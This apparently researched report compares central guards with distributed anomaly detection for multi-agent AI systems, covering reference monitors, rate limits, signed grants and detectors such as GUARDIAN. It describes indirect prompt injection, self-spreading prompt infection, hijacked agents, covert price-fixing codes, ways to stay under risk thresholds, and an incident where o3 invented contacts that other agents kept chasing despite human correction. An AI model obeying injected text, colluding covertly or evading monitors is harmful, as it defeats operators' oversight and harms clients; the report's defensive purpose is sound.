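# Central guards and distributed anomaly detection for safety in multi-agent AI systems

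## What is being enforced, and where can a check be placed?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, use software tools and act on one another's output. Its operators want it to follow certain rules, such as that no agent may exceed its budget or put customer records into outgoing mail. There are two main designs for enforcing such rules. A central guard inspects each message or action at a point that all traffic must pass through, and blocks the forbidden ones. Distributed anomaly detection lets the traffic through, monitors behaviour across the whole system and penalises agents that depart from the normal pattern. Both designs come from computer security, the first from the firewall and the second from the intrusion detection system.

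### Agents, messages and rules

In this report, an agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A tool can be a database query, a shell command or a payment. Software called the harness turns the model's text into those actions and feeds the results back. Agents affect each other through messages and through anything they share, such as a folder or a calendar. Many systems have an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and passes results between them. Reid and colleagues (2026) found that in mid-2026 companies still rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. The main exception was coding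 assistants that start worker agents for sub-tasks.

Suppose 100 trading agents buy and sell for clients in a marketplace. They send 10,000 messages a day, an average of 100 each, and 10 of those messages (one in a thousand) break a rule. A single company runs the exchange and, at first, all the agents. Its rules cover who may act (only agents with a registered signing key can place orders), how often (each agent may send at most 200 messages a day), on what (an agent may sell only goods that its own client has listed) and with what content (no message may reveal the lowest price a client would accept, or invite a rival to fix prices).

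Ordinary code can test a signature, a count or an ownership record. Such a test is a deterministic check, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for the same input and recorded state. Code can also require an order to contain a price and a quantity, but an invitation to fix prices can be worded in any way, so detecting one takes a semantic check, in which a model interprets the message and may be wrong. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a protection layer for applications built from agents, uses both kinds of check. Code rejects a direct route from a database agent to an email service, or a message type that the receiver does not accept, while semantic checks audit the text for leaked information.

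### Why checks on single agents fall short

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier study from the same institute by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), warns against trusting a group of agents just because each one has been thoroughly tested and its output filtered: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

One reason is that agents tend to treat the text they receive as authoritative, so a directive buried in one agent's output can spread to the next. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, call this prompt infection, and note that moderating individual interfaces then no longer isolates the fault. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a way to measure the spread. Each agent runs in sessions and reads its current goals from a file. The experimenters wrote a self-spreading message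 into one agent's file and followed it through a chain of further agents. They counted an infection only when the new agent's files held both the substance of the message and directives likely to make that agent pass it on. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop was about 16%. At that rate, an infected agent that meets seven others infects 1.12 of them on average. An average above one means the infection grows, as long as the rate does not keep falling from hop to hop.

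Removing the original attackers can come too late to save a system. *INFA-Guard* (2026) illustrates a case in which a defence detected and repaired the attacking agents, but the system still collapsed because other agents they had already infected remained active.

The harm from one bad output can also grow as other agents use it. *HARP* (2026) measured what happens when an attacker controls one specialist agent in a workflow and the other agents keep using its results. Lowering a single risk score did more damage than the other manipulations of this type, because later agents treated the score as evidence that the request was legitimate. Defences at the start of the workflow were not enough. The best defence tested compared the specialist's full working trace with its output before the output reached the orchestrator.

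Permission checks can also miss a confused deputy, which is security engineers' term for an agent that has permission for an action and performs it at the request of an agent that doesn't. The deputy is allowed to take the action, so a check on the deputy alone finds nothing wrong.

The other reason is that steps that each look harmless can combine to cause harm. *AGATE* (2026) describes the general case for agents with tools. Reading a file, editing a configuration, forwarding a message and installing a dependency may each be legitimate, and only their order, arguments and authorisation show whether together they cross a protected boundary.

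*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests the same pattern with private data. It splits a sensitive fact across several agents so that no agent holds all of it. In one example, the first agent had the names that matched customer numbers, another had each customer's purchases, and a third had the insurance claims. An attacker could ask each agent ordinary questions and work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The 119 scenarios included both harmful and harmless inferences. Defending agents that used only step-by-step reasoning refused just 31 to 39% of the sensitive queries on two of the three models tested. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so the reported leakage is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

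In the first of their two remedies, each defender tried to guess what the questioner was after. Refusals of sensitive queries rose to 89–97%, but success on the harmless tasks fell to 53–62%. In the second, the defenders pooled their records of past queries, and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries and kept harmless success at 66–70%. So an isolated agent can protect a secret if it is suspicious enough, but it lacks the information to tell a dangerous fragment from a useful one. Pooling records across agents supplies some of that information.

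### Three choices in one

Choosing between a central guard and distributed detection involves separate decisions about where the check sits, how it reaches a verdict, and what follows from that verdict. *Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), a since-superseded guide from the US standards agency NIST, already separated these questions. It divided a detector into information sources, analysis and response, and treated the machine it runs on as a further question.

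Where a check is placed determines what it can inspect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares placements ranging from a gateway in front of the agent, through the agent's own harness, to the operating system's kernel. A gateway can inspect the full content of every tool request that passes through it, but it misses actions that take another route, such as a network connection the agent opens directly. Kernel monitoring detects nearly every action but cannot see the content.

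A boundary guard is a component that inspects each message or action before it takes effect and can refuse it. It may sit at a choke point, which all traffic of a given kind must pass, or copies of it may run beside the agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single gateway is simpler to operate and audit but can slow a large fleet of agents. The gateway is also a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone disables or subverts the whole system's protection or operation. The alternative is a sidecar, a small program that intercepts one agent's outgoing calls, applies the local rules and forwards the calls to a central gateway for rules that span agents, such as a shared budget.

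A check placed beside an agent is still separate from it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rules on itself. The paper also adopts a condition from network research that a rule is binding only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point.

Statistics are the third way a check can judge behaviour, after code and models. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a learned or stated pattern of normal behaviour, so it needs no rule about the particular act. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) describes network tools that do this by looking for unusual flows, such as when a client machine starts providing services to other machines.

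A verdict can lead to a block, an alert or a sanction. Blocking requires a check in the path of the traffic, before the action takes effect. Alerts and sanctions can come afterwards, so they can draw on a longer record. Graduated sanctions start mild and become more severe with repeated or more serious violations, ranging from a warning to exclusion. Sanctions require a culprit, and there is not always one. Reid and colleagues (2026) point to harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step to attribute to anyone.

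A check can be deterministic or statistical whether it is central or distributed. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) describes a deterministic check that runs on every machine in an ordinary network under a central policy. Many companies at the time let only a few designated machines receive mail from outside, but once a message was past the firewall, any inside machine could contact any other. Bellovin proposed that the administrator write the policy once and that management software, which would now be called the control plane, hold it and send it to every machine. Each machine would then accept mail only from the gateway, identified by a cryptographic certificate, so that even a compromised neighbour could not reach it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for agents in engineering, with rules and their versions held centrally and enforced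 close to each agent or tool.

Detection tends to become centralised. Bellovin conceded that for a distributed firewall to detect intrusions as well, every machine would have to forward its observations to a central location for correlation. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) builds a central system of this kind for AI agents. Each operation produces a signed record, and software in a single pipeline tests these records against 25 written policies. The response has five levels, from allowing the action to quarantining the agent. For a violation, it starts at a base level and rises one level each time the agent's history grows by a fixed number of entries.

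| System | Where the check sits | How it judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellovin's distributed firewall | At every machine, under central policy | Code | Block |
| *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry* | In one central pipeline | Code | Five levels, from allow to quarantine |
| Pooled defence of Patil and colleagues | At each agent, with a shared record | Model | Block |
| Network behaviour analysis, in NIST's account | On the organisation's internal traffic | Statistics | Alert or block, as the administrator sets it |

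### Four sources of trouble

The best arrangement depends partly on who or what causes the violations. An outside attacker controls no agent and instead plants instructions in the material that agents read, which is called indirect prompt injection. In the marketplace, a product description could contain a hidden instruction to sell at any price.

A compromised agent follows an attacker's instructions, whether the attacker reached it directly or another agent infected it. It still has a valid key and a trading history, so it passes an identity check.

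A faulty agent can cause harm without an adversary. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name in shared storage, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The operators eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. A guard that inspected only messages would have missed the file. Unlike an attacker, however, a faulty agent does not study the guard and adapt to it. Bisconti and colleagues place faults and attacks on a continuum, since an attacker can exploit the same feedback between agents that produces spontaneous failures, and it may be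 hard to tell the two apart from traffic alone.

Last, the guard itself can be compromised. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a gateway used at one large organisation, acknowledges that centralising access also concentrates risk, because the gateway handles the credentials for every model provider and so becomes a high-value target. According to NIST, attackers also often target detection systems, either to stop them detecting attacks or to steal what they record about weaknesses elsewhere. The earliest detectors ran on the machines they protected, and Bace and Mell observe that an intruder who took over such a machine could switch the detector off.

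### Both designs in the marketplace

Under the central design, the 100 agents have no network connection except to the company's gateway. When an agent sends an offer, code at the gateway verifies the signature, adds one to the agent's daily count and checks whether its client listed the goods. A model then checks the text for leaked prices or an invitation to collude. The gateway forwards the offer to the other trader only if it passes every check; otherwise it refuses the offer and logs the reason. All messages wait in the same queue for these checks, including the day's 9,990 harmless ones. If one of the day's ten violations is an agent's 201st message, the code always catches it. If another is a veiled hint about a client's lowest price, catching it depends on how well the model interprets the text.

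Under the distributed design, traders send offers directly to each other. A small monitor beside each agent records whom the agent wrote to, when, and at what price, and shares summaries with the other monitors or with a common analysis service. These records are used to establish what normal trading looks like. An agent that sells thirty times in one afternoon to the same buyer, always below the market price, stands out even though each sale satisfies the written rules. The company first warns that agent's operator, then cuts the agent's daily allowance, then suspends it, and excludes it if the pattern continues. The thirty sales have already gone through by the time the warning is sent, so the penalties can only limit what happens afterward.

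## What does a boundary guard check, and what can it guarantee?

In the marketplace, an agent that sells for a coffee importer offers another trader forty sacks at 210 dollars each. The message has fixed fields for the sender, receiver, message type, goods, quantity and price, plus a free-text note in which the agent says its client would hate to ship the sacks home again. Before the offer reaches the buyer, the company's gateway runs five checks on it. Ordinary code runs the first four, and a model runs the fifth. Real gateways already combine several of these. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes one, agentgateway, that gives a company a single place to manage authentication, authorisation, rate limits and routing.

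### One message, five checks

The gateway first checks who sent the offer. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, and the gateway holds the matching public key. With a signature alone, anyone who copies a signed message can send it again. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard for controlling what agents may do, prevents this by having the receiving system send the agent a challenge, a random number that works once and expires after 30 seconds. The agent signs that number together with the request's address and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its contents. Passing this check guarantees that someone with the agent's key signed exactly this offer within the last 30 seconds.

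Fernandez states that this guarantee assumes the private key has stayed secret and the gateway started with the right public key. An attacker who substitutes a key during the initial set-up defeats every later check. If someone steals the private key, the gateway can't distinguish their messages from the owner's until it receives notice that the key has been revoked.

Next, the gateway looks up whether this sender may make offers to this receiver, and whether its client has listed the coffee. The InfoQ article *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change* gives a sample policy for an agent that reviews code. The agent may read the repository, comment on proposed changes and run a scanner, but it may not merge changes or read stored secrets. If the gateway's code is correct, it blocks every action that the policy doesn't allow. However, it also enforces any permission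 that an administrator granted by mistake, and it relies on up-to-date records of who owns what.

The rate check usually takes the form of a token bucket. As *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, defines it, a bucket fills with tokens at a steady rate *r* until it holds its maximum, *b*. A message may pass if the bucket holds enough tokens to pay for it, and the gateway then removes them. A long message can cost more than a short one. If every message costs one token, an agent can spend at most the *b* tokens in the bucket at the start plus the *rt* tokens that arrive during a time *t*:

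messages sent in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 a minute, an agent can send 20 messages at once and no more than 80 in an hour. The bound is exact if the gateway reads and updates the count in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two messages that arrive together could both use the last token.

The bound applies to each agent separately, so 100 traders can each send 80 messages in the same hour, for a total of 8,000, when the marketplace normally carries about 417. A second bucket for the whole marketplace would cap the total, but a few busy agents could use up its tokens and block the others. If several gateways divide the traffic, they must share the count. The example settings also let an agent send 20 + 1,440 = 1,460 messages over a full day, more than seven times the marketplace's daily limit of 200. Adding one token every eight minutes instead would keep every 24-hour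 period within 200 and still allow a burst of 20.

The fourth check compares the message with a template. An offer must contain a positive quantity, a price and the name of the goods, and may contain no fields that the template lacks. The template has to be strict because two programs can interpret a sloppy message differently. If an offer had two price fields, the gateway might check one while the buyer's software acted on the other. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a control system for agents that manage a company's computers, uses a message format that rules out duplicate fields, unknown fields, malformed characters and anything after the end of the message. If a message passes, the buyer's software is guaranteed to receive a known shape, as long as both sides interpret the format identically. The check accepts any text in the note.

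Finally, a model reads the note. The remark about shipping the sacks home may reveal that the importer would accept far less than 210 dollars, or it may be small talk. The model judges which it is, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be correct.

The gateway verifies the signature before it deducts tokens, because otherwise an impostor could use up another agent's allowance. The format check comes after the rate check, so malformed messages also count against their sender. The model is the slowest part and uses the most compute, so it receives only messages that have passed every other check.

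### Conditions on the guard itself

All of this assumes that the message reaches the guard and that the guard works as written. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) turned those assumptions into design requirements. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel concluded that the main danger was a malicious user with legitimate access. A compromised trading agent with a valid key poses much the same threat.

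The panel built its proposal on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be shown to be complete.

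GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer of the time, is an example of a system that fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when the program needed to read from or write to a device, the operating system did this on its behalf with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken through its protections.

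The requirement that every relevant action pass through the guard, with no other route available, is now known as complete mediation. This is why the agents in the marketplace have no network connection except to the gateway. He and Yu list the routes that an operator of infrastructure agents would have to find and close, including direct programming interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' tools and access tokens that one process inherits from another. A hook inside the agent's own software closes none of them. Inspecting the guard's traffic cannot establish complete mediation, because an action that takes another route does not appear in that traffic. Somebody therefore has to list the routes and keep the list current.

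The code for a signature check, a counter or a template can be short enough for a team to examine in full, as the size condition requires. A language model with billions of parameters cannot, so a guard that uses one to check content has a part that nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. A sensible design lets the model only refuse, so that its mistakes cannot undo a refusal by the code and the verifiable part stays small.

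Anderson also noted that the reference monitor leaves reliable user identification, physical security and protected communications to other mechanisms. It assumes that the hardware works.

### Rules a guard can and cannot enforce

Even a guard that meets all three conditions can enforce only certain rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced by mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. These mechanisms have only the record of the run so far, with no information about what the system will do later or would have done with different inputs.

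Schneider derived three requirements from this. First, it must be possible to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs. Second, once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation may repair it, because the run could end at that moment. Third, every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that satisfy all three are safety properties, which say that some particular bad thing never happens. Written out, if a run σ breaks the rule, then there is a step *i* such that

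σ[..*i*] followed by τ breaks the rule, for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ. The violation shows at a definite point, and the guard can refuse the step that would complete it.

The limit of 200 messages a day and the rule that only agents with a registered key may place orders are both safety properties. A promise that every buyer who pays will eventually receive the goods is not, because the delivery might still come however long the buyer has waited. Schneider discusses almost the same case. A guard can prevent a seller from doing anything else between payment and delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

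A guard cannot guarantee secrecy either, for a different reason. Suppose the coffee agent opens at 210 dollars. If it would open at 210 whatever its client's limit is, the offer reveals nothing about that limit. If it always opens five per cent above the limit, an observant buyer can infer from the same offer that the importer would accept 200. The guard receives the same message in both cases. Whether the message leaks information depends on what the agent would have written if the limit had been different, and that cannot be determined from a single run. Schneider shows that this is true of information-flow rules in general, so a watch-and-stop mechanism cannot enforce them exactly.

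When a guard cannot enforce the rule that is wanted, the usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that implies it. For example, the company could require every agent to take its opening price from a public list. Opening prices would then reveal nothing about clients' limits, but the gateway would also refuse many harmless offers. Schneider notes the extreme case, in which a rule that forbids every run prevents all violations but makes the system unusable.

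The guard cannot enforce every safety property either. A rule that no agent may wait longer than five seconds for the gateway is violated at a definite point, but the guard cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, the guard can halt the system before it exceeds the limit.

Real gateways usually refuse a message and let the agent continue. Schneider found that responding this way does not let a guard enforce more rules. A guard that can insert actions on an agent's behalf, or suppress some and let the run continue, can enforce somewhat more, because it can repair a run as well as stop it.

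Several guards in a row enforce all of their rules, so the company can write and verify each rule separately. Adding the fallible content check does not weaken the guarantee on signatures or quotas, but it can block messages that every other check would have passed.

### Rules that depend on history

A guard's decisions can depend on what has already happened. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which addresses a simple form of data theft. The guard needs only two states. It permits messages in the first state until a file is read, then moves to the second and blocks all messages from then on. Basin and colleagues (2012), who later extended Schneider's theory, also give history-based access rules as an example of what such a monitor can enforce.

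Agent Control Protocol applies this idea to requests that are acceptable one by one but harmful in series. It gives each request a risk score with a fixed formula:

risk = min(100, action + resource + context + recent history + anomaly)

A payment request starts with a score of 35 points. A sensitive account adds 15 points, a restricted account adds 45, and a request from outside the corporate network adds 20. The last two terms in the formula depend on the agent's record, for example recent denials or an unusual number of similar requests. At the standard setting, the system approves requests that score up to 39, refers those from 40 to 69 to a supervisor, and denies anything higher. After three denials within ten minutes, the agent can do nothing until a cooldown ends. The formula contains no learned model, so the same request and record always produce the same decision. Fernandez therefore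 distinguishes it from anomaly detection, even though one of its terms is called an anomaly score.

In the main test, one agent made 500 transfer requests, each worth 35 points before the agent's history was counted. A version without memory approved all 500. The protocol approved two, began referring requests to a supervisor after three actions and began denying them after eleven. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because a system that keeps no count cannot enforce a limit on repetition, whatever formula it uses. In Fernandez's own comparison with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, the engine's ordinary configuration allowed ten identical transfers in a row. When another program supplied request counts, the engine could approximate the protocol's limit, but nothing ensured that the count and the decision stayed synchronized.

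Keeping a record of past requests can also cause wrong refusals. In an earlier version of the protocol, frequent harmless operations in one setting raised an agent's score in an unrelated one. The current version fixes this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, but an agent that spreads its requests over many resources now raises each count more slowly.

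In a short demonstration with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, such rules blocked an attack but also a legitimate request. Fernandez hid an instruction in the output of a weather tool, and the model obeyed it twice, each time trying to transfer 9,999 to an attacker's account. The protocol gave both transfers a score of 80 and denied them. It then denied a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars to a savings account, because the demonstration treated all transfers as restricted and the formula did not include the recipient or the amount. This third denial locked the agent out for 300 seconds. Fernandez suggests that in practice a savings account would be classed as sensitive rather than restricted, and the request would go to a supervisor.

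The history also covers only one agent. When several agents make similar requests on a shared resource, each gets two approvals before its score rises too far, so *N* agents get 2*N* approvals, and the marketplace's 100 agents would get 200. Fernandez presents this as a success because agents get no more approvals by coordinating than they would by acting separately. But an operator who needs to cap the total has the same problem as with the token bucket, because the total grows with the number of agents. An adversary who knows the formula can also keep each request's score below the threshold.

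Fernandez checked the protocol's logic with a program that explored about 4.3 billion states of a two-agent version and found no violation of its eleven safety rules. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with the design, but it does not show that 35 is the right number of points for a payment. The guarantee also depends on an orderly record. If the database lets two simultaneous requests read the same history, both may pass when only one should.

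### Binding an approval to one action

KedgeFlow deals with that last problem and others that arise between an approval and the action. He and Yu give the example of an agent that has permission to take a test machine out of service. The agent might present the permission but name a production database as the target. Two tasks might use the permission at the same time. If the reply to a command gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the command took effect and may repeat it.

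One solution is a signed grant for one exact action on one exact target, tied to an allowance that works only once. The agent holds no credentials for the target. It presents the grant to a gateway, which checks the grant against the request and marks the allowance as used in a shared database. The gateway then obtains a credential for the target, confirms that the policy still applies and sends the command. Marking the allowance is a single indivisible step, so if two requests try to use the same allowance at once, one must fail. If a reply is lost, the allowance stays used and the gateway reports the outcome as unknown.

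He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can use each allowance, and that every command that goes through the gateway matches a grant from a trusted issuer, even if an attacker controls the agent. The proofs assume that the issuer is honest, that nobody can restore the database to an earlier state, and that no command can bypass the gateway. In a test of the first property, 6,560 simultaneous attempts competed for 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each.

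They then ran twelve tests of the boundary, in which a script played the part of a compromised agent.

| What the script tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Follow a harmful order planted in a set of operating instructions | No grant, no effect |
| Use a forged approval from a tool's reply | No grant, no effect |
| Change the target after approval | Refused, allowance unused |
| Change other details after approval | Refused, allowance unused |
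| Alter the contents of a signed grant | Refused, allowance unused |
| Use a grant meant for a different gateway | Refused, allowance unused |
| Call the gateway without a grant | No effect |
| Call the gateway with an invalid grant | No effect |
| Send the same request 32 times at once | One change, 31 refusals |
| Repeat a request after a lost reply | One change, second call refused |
| Request a harmful action under a permissive policy | The action went through |
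| Contact the target directly, by three routes | All three attempts failed |

The most important limit is that exact enforcement cannot correct a policy that authorises the wrong thing. He and Yu included the permissive policy to show this. Under that policy, the harmful command had a valid grant, so the gateway confirmed that everything matched and sent the command on.

The three failed attempts to contact the target directly are limited evidence because they covered only those routes, and the test program itself contained the credential that protected the target. An attacker who stole that credential might get through. The whole evaluation ran on one workstation, with simulated logins, a mock target, and no language model. The tests show that the code does what the design specifies, but they do not measure an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal.

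Grants that are each valid can also cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service with three machines that needs at least two of them. One agent gets approval to shut down the first machine, and another gets approval to shut down the second. Each approval is reasonable when granted, but if both agents go ahead, the service fails. The current version of KedgeFlow cannot prevent this because each grant has its own allowance and nothing coordinates the two.

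### Where the guarantee ends

A hijacked agent still has its key, its permissions and its remaining tokens, and it can still format a request correctly. InfoQ gives the example of an agent that refunds the wrong customer. The request is well formed and fully authenticated, but the agent should never have made it. The gateway can use identity checks to confirm which program is calling, but not what the program is trying to achieve.

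The coded checks still limit the damage. A hijacked coffee agent cannot impersonate another trader, sell goods that its client never listed or send a 201st message. But it can sell all of its client's coffee to an accomplice for a dollar a sack, because every field of that offer is valid. The company could have code enforce a minimum price for each client, but it would then have to collect every client's lowest acceptable price and store it at the gateway, and the content rule exists to keep that price secret.

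The semantic check handles the remaining matters of judgement, and it makes errors in both directions. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. At a rate of one per cent, the gateway would refuse about 100 of the marketplace's 9,990 harmless messages every day. InfoQ mentions the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter mistakes an innocent name for profanity. False negatives let through messages such as a veiled price or an invitation to collude. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so someone has to decide which matters more. InfoQ observes that this decision tends to fall to the team that runs the gateway, which also has to sort out false alarms.

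That team may also lack relevant facts, because an application often has context that the gateway does not. For this reason, InfoQ leaves open how much policy belongs at the gateway and how much in the application. The importer's own software might have a record that the sacks are about to spoil, which would make the agent's small talk a strong hint.

Testing can estimate the error rates, but it cannot provide a guarantee. Anderson's panel made the same point about the expert teams that tried to break into the computers of the day. A team could show that a system was insecure by finding a flaw, but finding none left the system's security unknown.

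The company could avoid most of this judgement by deleting the note field. An offer would then contain only goods, quantity and price, and code could check every field without a model interpreting any text. But traders could no longer explain a defect or arrange a delivery date, and two agents that wanted to fix prices could still signal to each other secretly through the last digits of their offers. Fernandez acknowledges that inspecting individual messages does not reveal hidden codes between colluding agents, and places such codes outside the protocol's scope.

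## How does anomaly detection find a misbehaving agent?

The hijacked coffee agent offers to sell coffee to an accomplice at a dollar a sack. The offer passes every coded check at the gateway, but the price is far from what the agent usually asks and from what other traders ask for coffee. Anomaly detectors look for such deviations, and they vary mainly in where they get their definition of normal.

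### From messages to a score

Most detectors for AI agents represent the system as a graph, where each agent is a node and each message is an edge from sender to receiver. A day's trading in the marketplace gives 100 nodes and 10,000 edges. A small language model turns each agent's text into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The detector learns what normal behaviour looks like, usually from runs in which nothing went wrong, because examples of attacks are scarce and new attacks may look different from known ones. Many detectors use a graph neural network, which combines the numbers representing each agent with those of its neighbours, so the result reflects both what the agent wrote and whose messages it received.

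The detector gives new behaviour an anomaly score, which measures its distance from the normal pattern, and flags any score above a threshold. Suppose the coffee agent's past offers average 210 dollars with a standard deviation of 5. An offer at one dollar is about 42 standard deviations below the average, and an offer at 200 is two below. A threshold of three catches the theft and allows the ordinary discount, but it also flags an honest 190-dollar offer on sacks that are about to spoil. Raising the threshold to five would allow that offer, but it would also miss a theft at 186 dollars.

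Once the system has flagged a problem, it can drop a single edge, cut all of an agent's edges so that other agents no longer receive its messages, or alert a person, who may decide on a milder penalty.

### GUARDIAN

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) applies this method to agents that debate a question. Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and answers again in the next round. An agent may invent a fact that the others adopt, which Zhou and colleagues call hallucination amplification. An attacker may also rewrite one agent's instructions or alter messages between agents.

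GUARDIAN's graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so four agents over three rounds make twelve nodes. An edge runs from an answer to each agent that uses it in the next round, so an error that spreads leaves a trail of connected nodes.

The detector compresses this graph and then tries to rebuild it. Two layers of a graph neural network combine each node with others up to two steps away, and a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, combines the rounds so far. Two decoders then reconstruct the latest round from the compressed version. One rebuilds the embeddings of the answers, and the other rebuilds the connections. The compressed version holds fewer numbers than the original, so the network cannot copy everything and does best on patterns that recur. Training minimises

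reconstruction error = *α* × error in the answers + (1 − *α*) × error in the connections

together with a penalty on how much information the compressed version keeps. The error in the answers is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings. Accuracy was best with *α* between 0.3 and 0.5, so both parts matter. An agent's anomaly score comes from the same comparison: the worse the rebuilt version matches its real answer and connections, the higher the score.

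In each round, GUARDIAN retrains on the current and earlier rounds, excluding nodes it has already removed, rather than on a separate set of healthy debates. This lets it adapt to any topic and check every debate, but its definition of normal comes from the same agents it is checking. If three of four agents adopt the same invented fact, the fourth agent's correct answer is the unusual one, and the score doesn't show that it is correct. An agent that changes slowly could also shift what the detector treats as normal.

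As specified, GUARDIAN removes every node whose score exceeds a threshold, but in the worked examples it removes only the highest-scoring node. In one example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem, and GUARDIAN removed an agent that turned out to be malicious. The other three still disagreed, so it removed one that had hallucinated, and the last two agreed on the right answer. Because some agent always has the highest score, this rule would also remove a properly working agent when the agents merely disagree. This does little harm in a debate, where every agent works on the same question, but in the marketplace it would leave the removed agent's client without an agent to sell its coffee.

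For their tests, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), MATH (competition problems), FEVER (claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia) and Biographies (facts about computer scientists). They ran each test three times, mostly with four agents, on models released in 2024 or earlier. One baseline was a plain debate without any defence. Another was DyLAN, a framework that selects the most useful agents as it goes and stops when they agree. Three others, SelfCheckGPT, Challenger and Inspector, have a model check answers for errors. The results on MATH show the general pattern:

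| Fault | Model | Plain debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.6% | 40.8% | 56.2% |
| Hallucination | GPT-4o | 52.3% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Attacked agent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| Attacked agent | GPT-4o | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Altered messages | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.1% | 41.3% | 53.9% |
| Altered messages | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

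GUARDIAN outscored DyLAN by 9 to 15 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only about two points with GPT-4o. That is two questions in a sample of 100, which could be chance. DyLAN is not a security tool, so most of the recovery with GPT-4o was possible without an anomaly detector. GUARDIAN also made few calls to the language model, because agents stop making calls once they are removed. With GPT-4o on MATH, it needed 3.8 calls per question under hallucination, compared with 8 for a plain debate.

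Zhou and colleagues also report an anomaly detection rate of between 66.9% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset and the fault. Each round scores one if the flagged agent was faulty and zero otherwise, and earlier rounds count for more. The rate is therefore closer to the share of removals that hit the right agent than to the share of faulty agents caught. They report no false-positive rate. Identifying the faulty agent did not guarantee a good answer. The highest detection rate, 94.7%, came from FEVER with altered messages, where the group's final accuracy was 35.3% on a task with three possible answers.

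The tests involved at most seven agents. On MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the accuracy of a simpler version that ignores earlier rounds rose from 49.3% to 53.2%. The other datasets show no such decline, so it may be specific to MATH, but it is a reason not to assume that the method would work for 100 traders.

### Other definitions of normal

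XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compares each agent with the average of all agents in the same conversation. Pan and colleagues published it at ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics. The detector works at two levels because an attack may hide in a few words of an otherwise harmless reply. One score measures how far an agent's whole reply lies from the average reply, and the other does the same for its tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text. After putting both on a common scale, XG-Guard combines them:

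final score = reply score + covariance × token score

The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to rank agents in the same order and negative when they tend to rank them in opposite orders. A few striking words from an attacker can distort the token average so much that honest agents look like the outliers. A negative covariance corrects for this by reversing the token score's effect. Without this correction, performance on one set of attacks through tools fell from 99.6% to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

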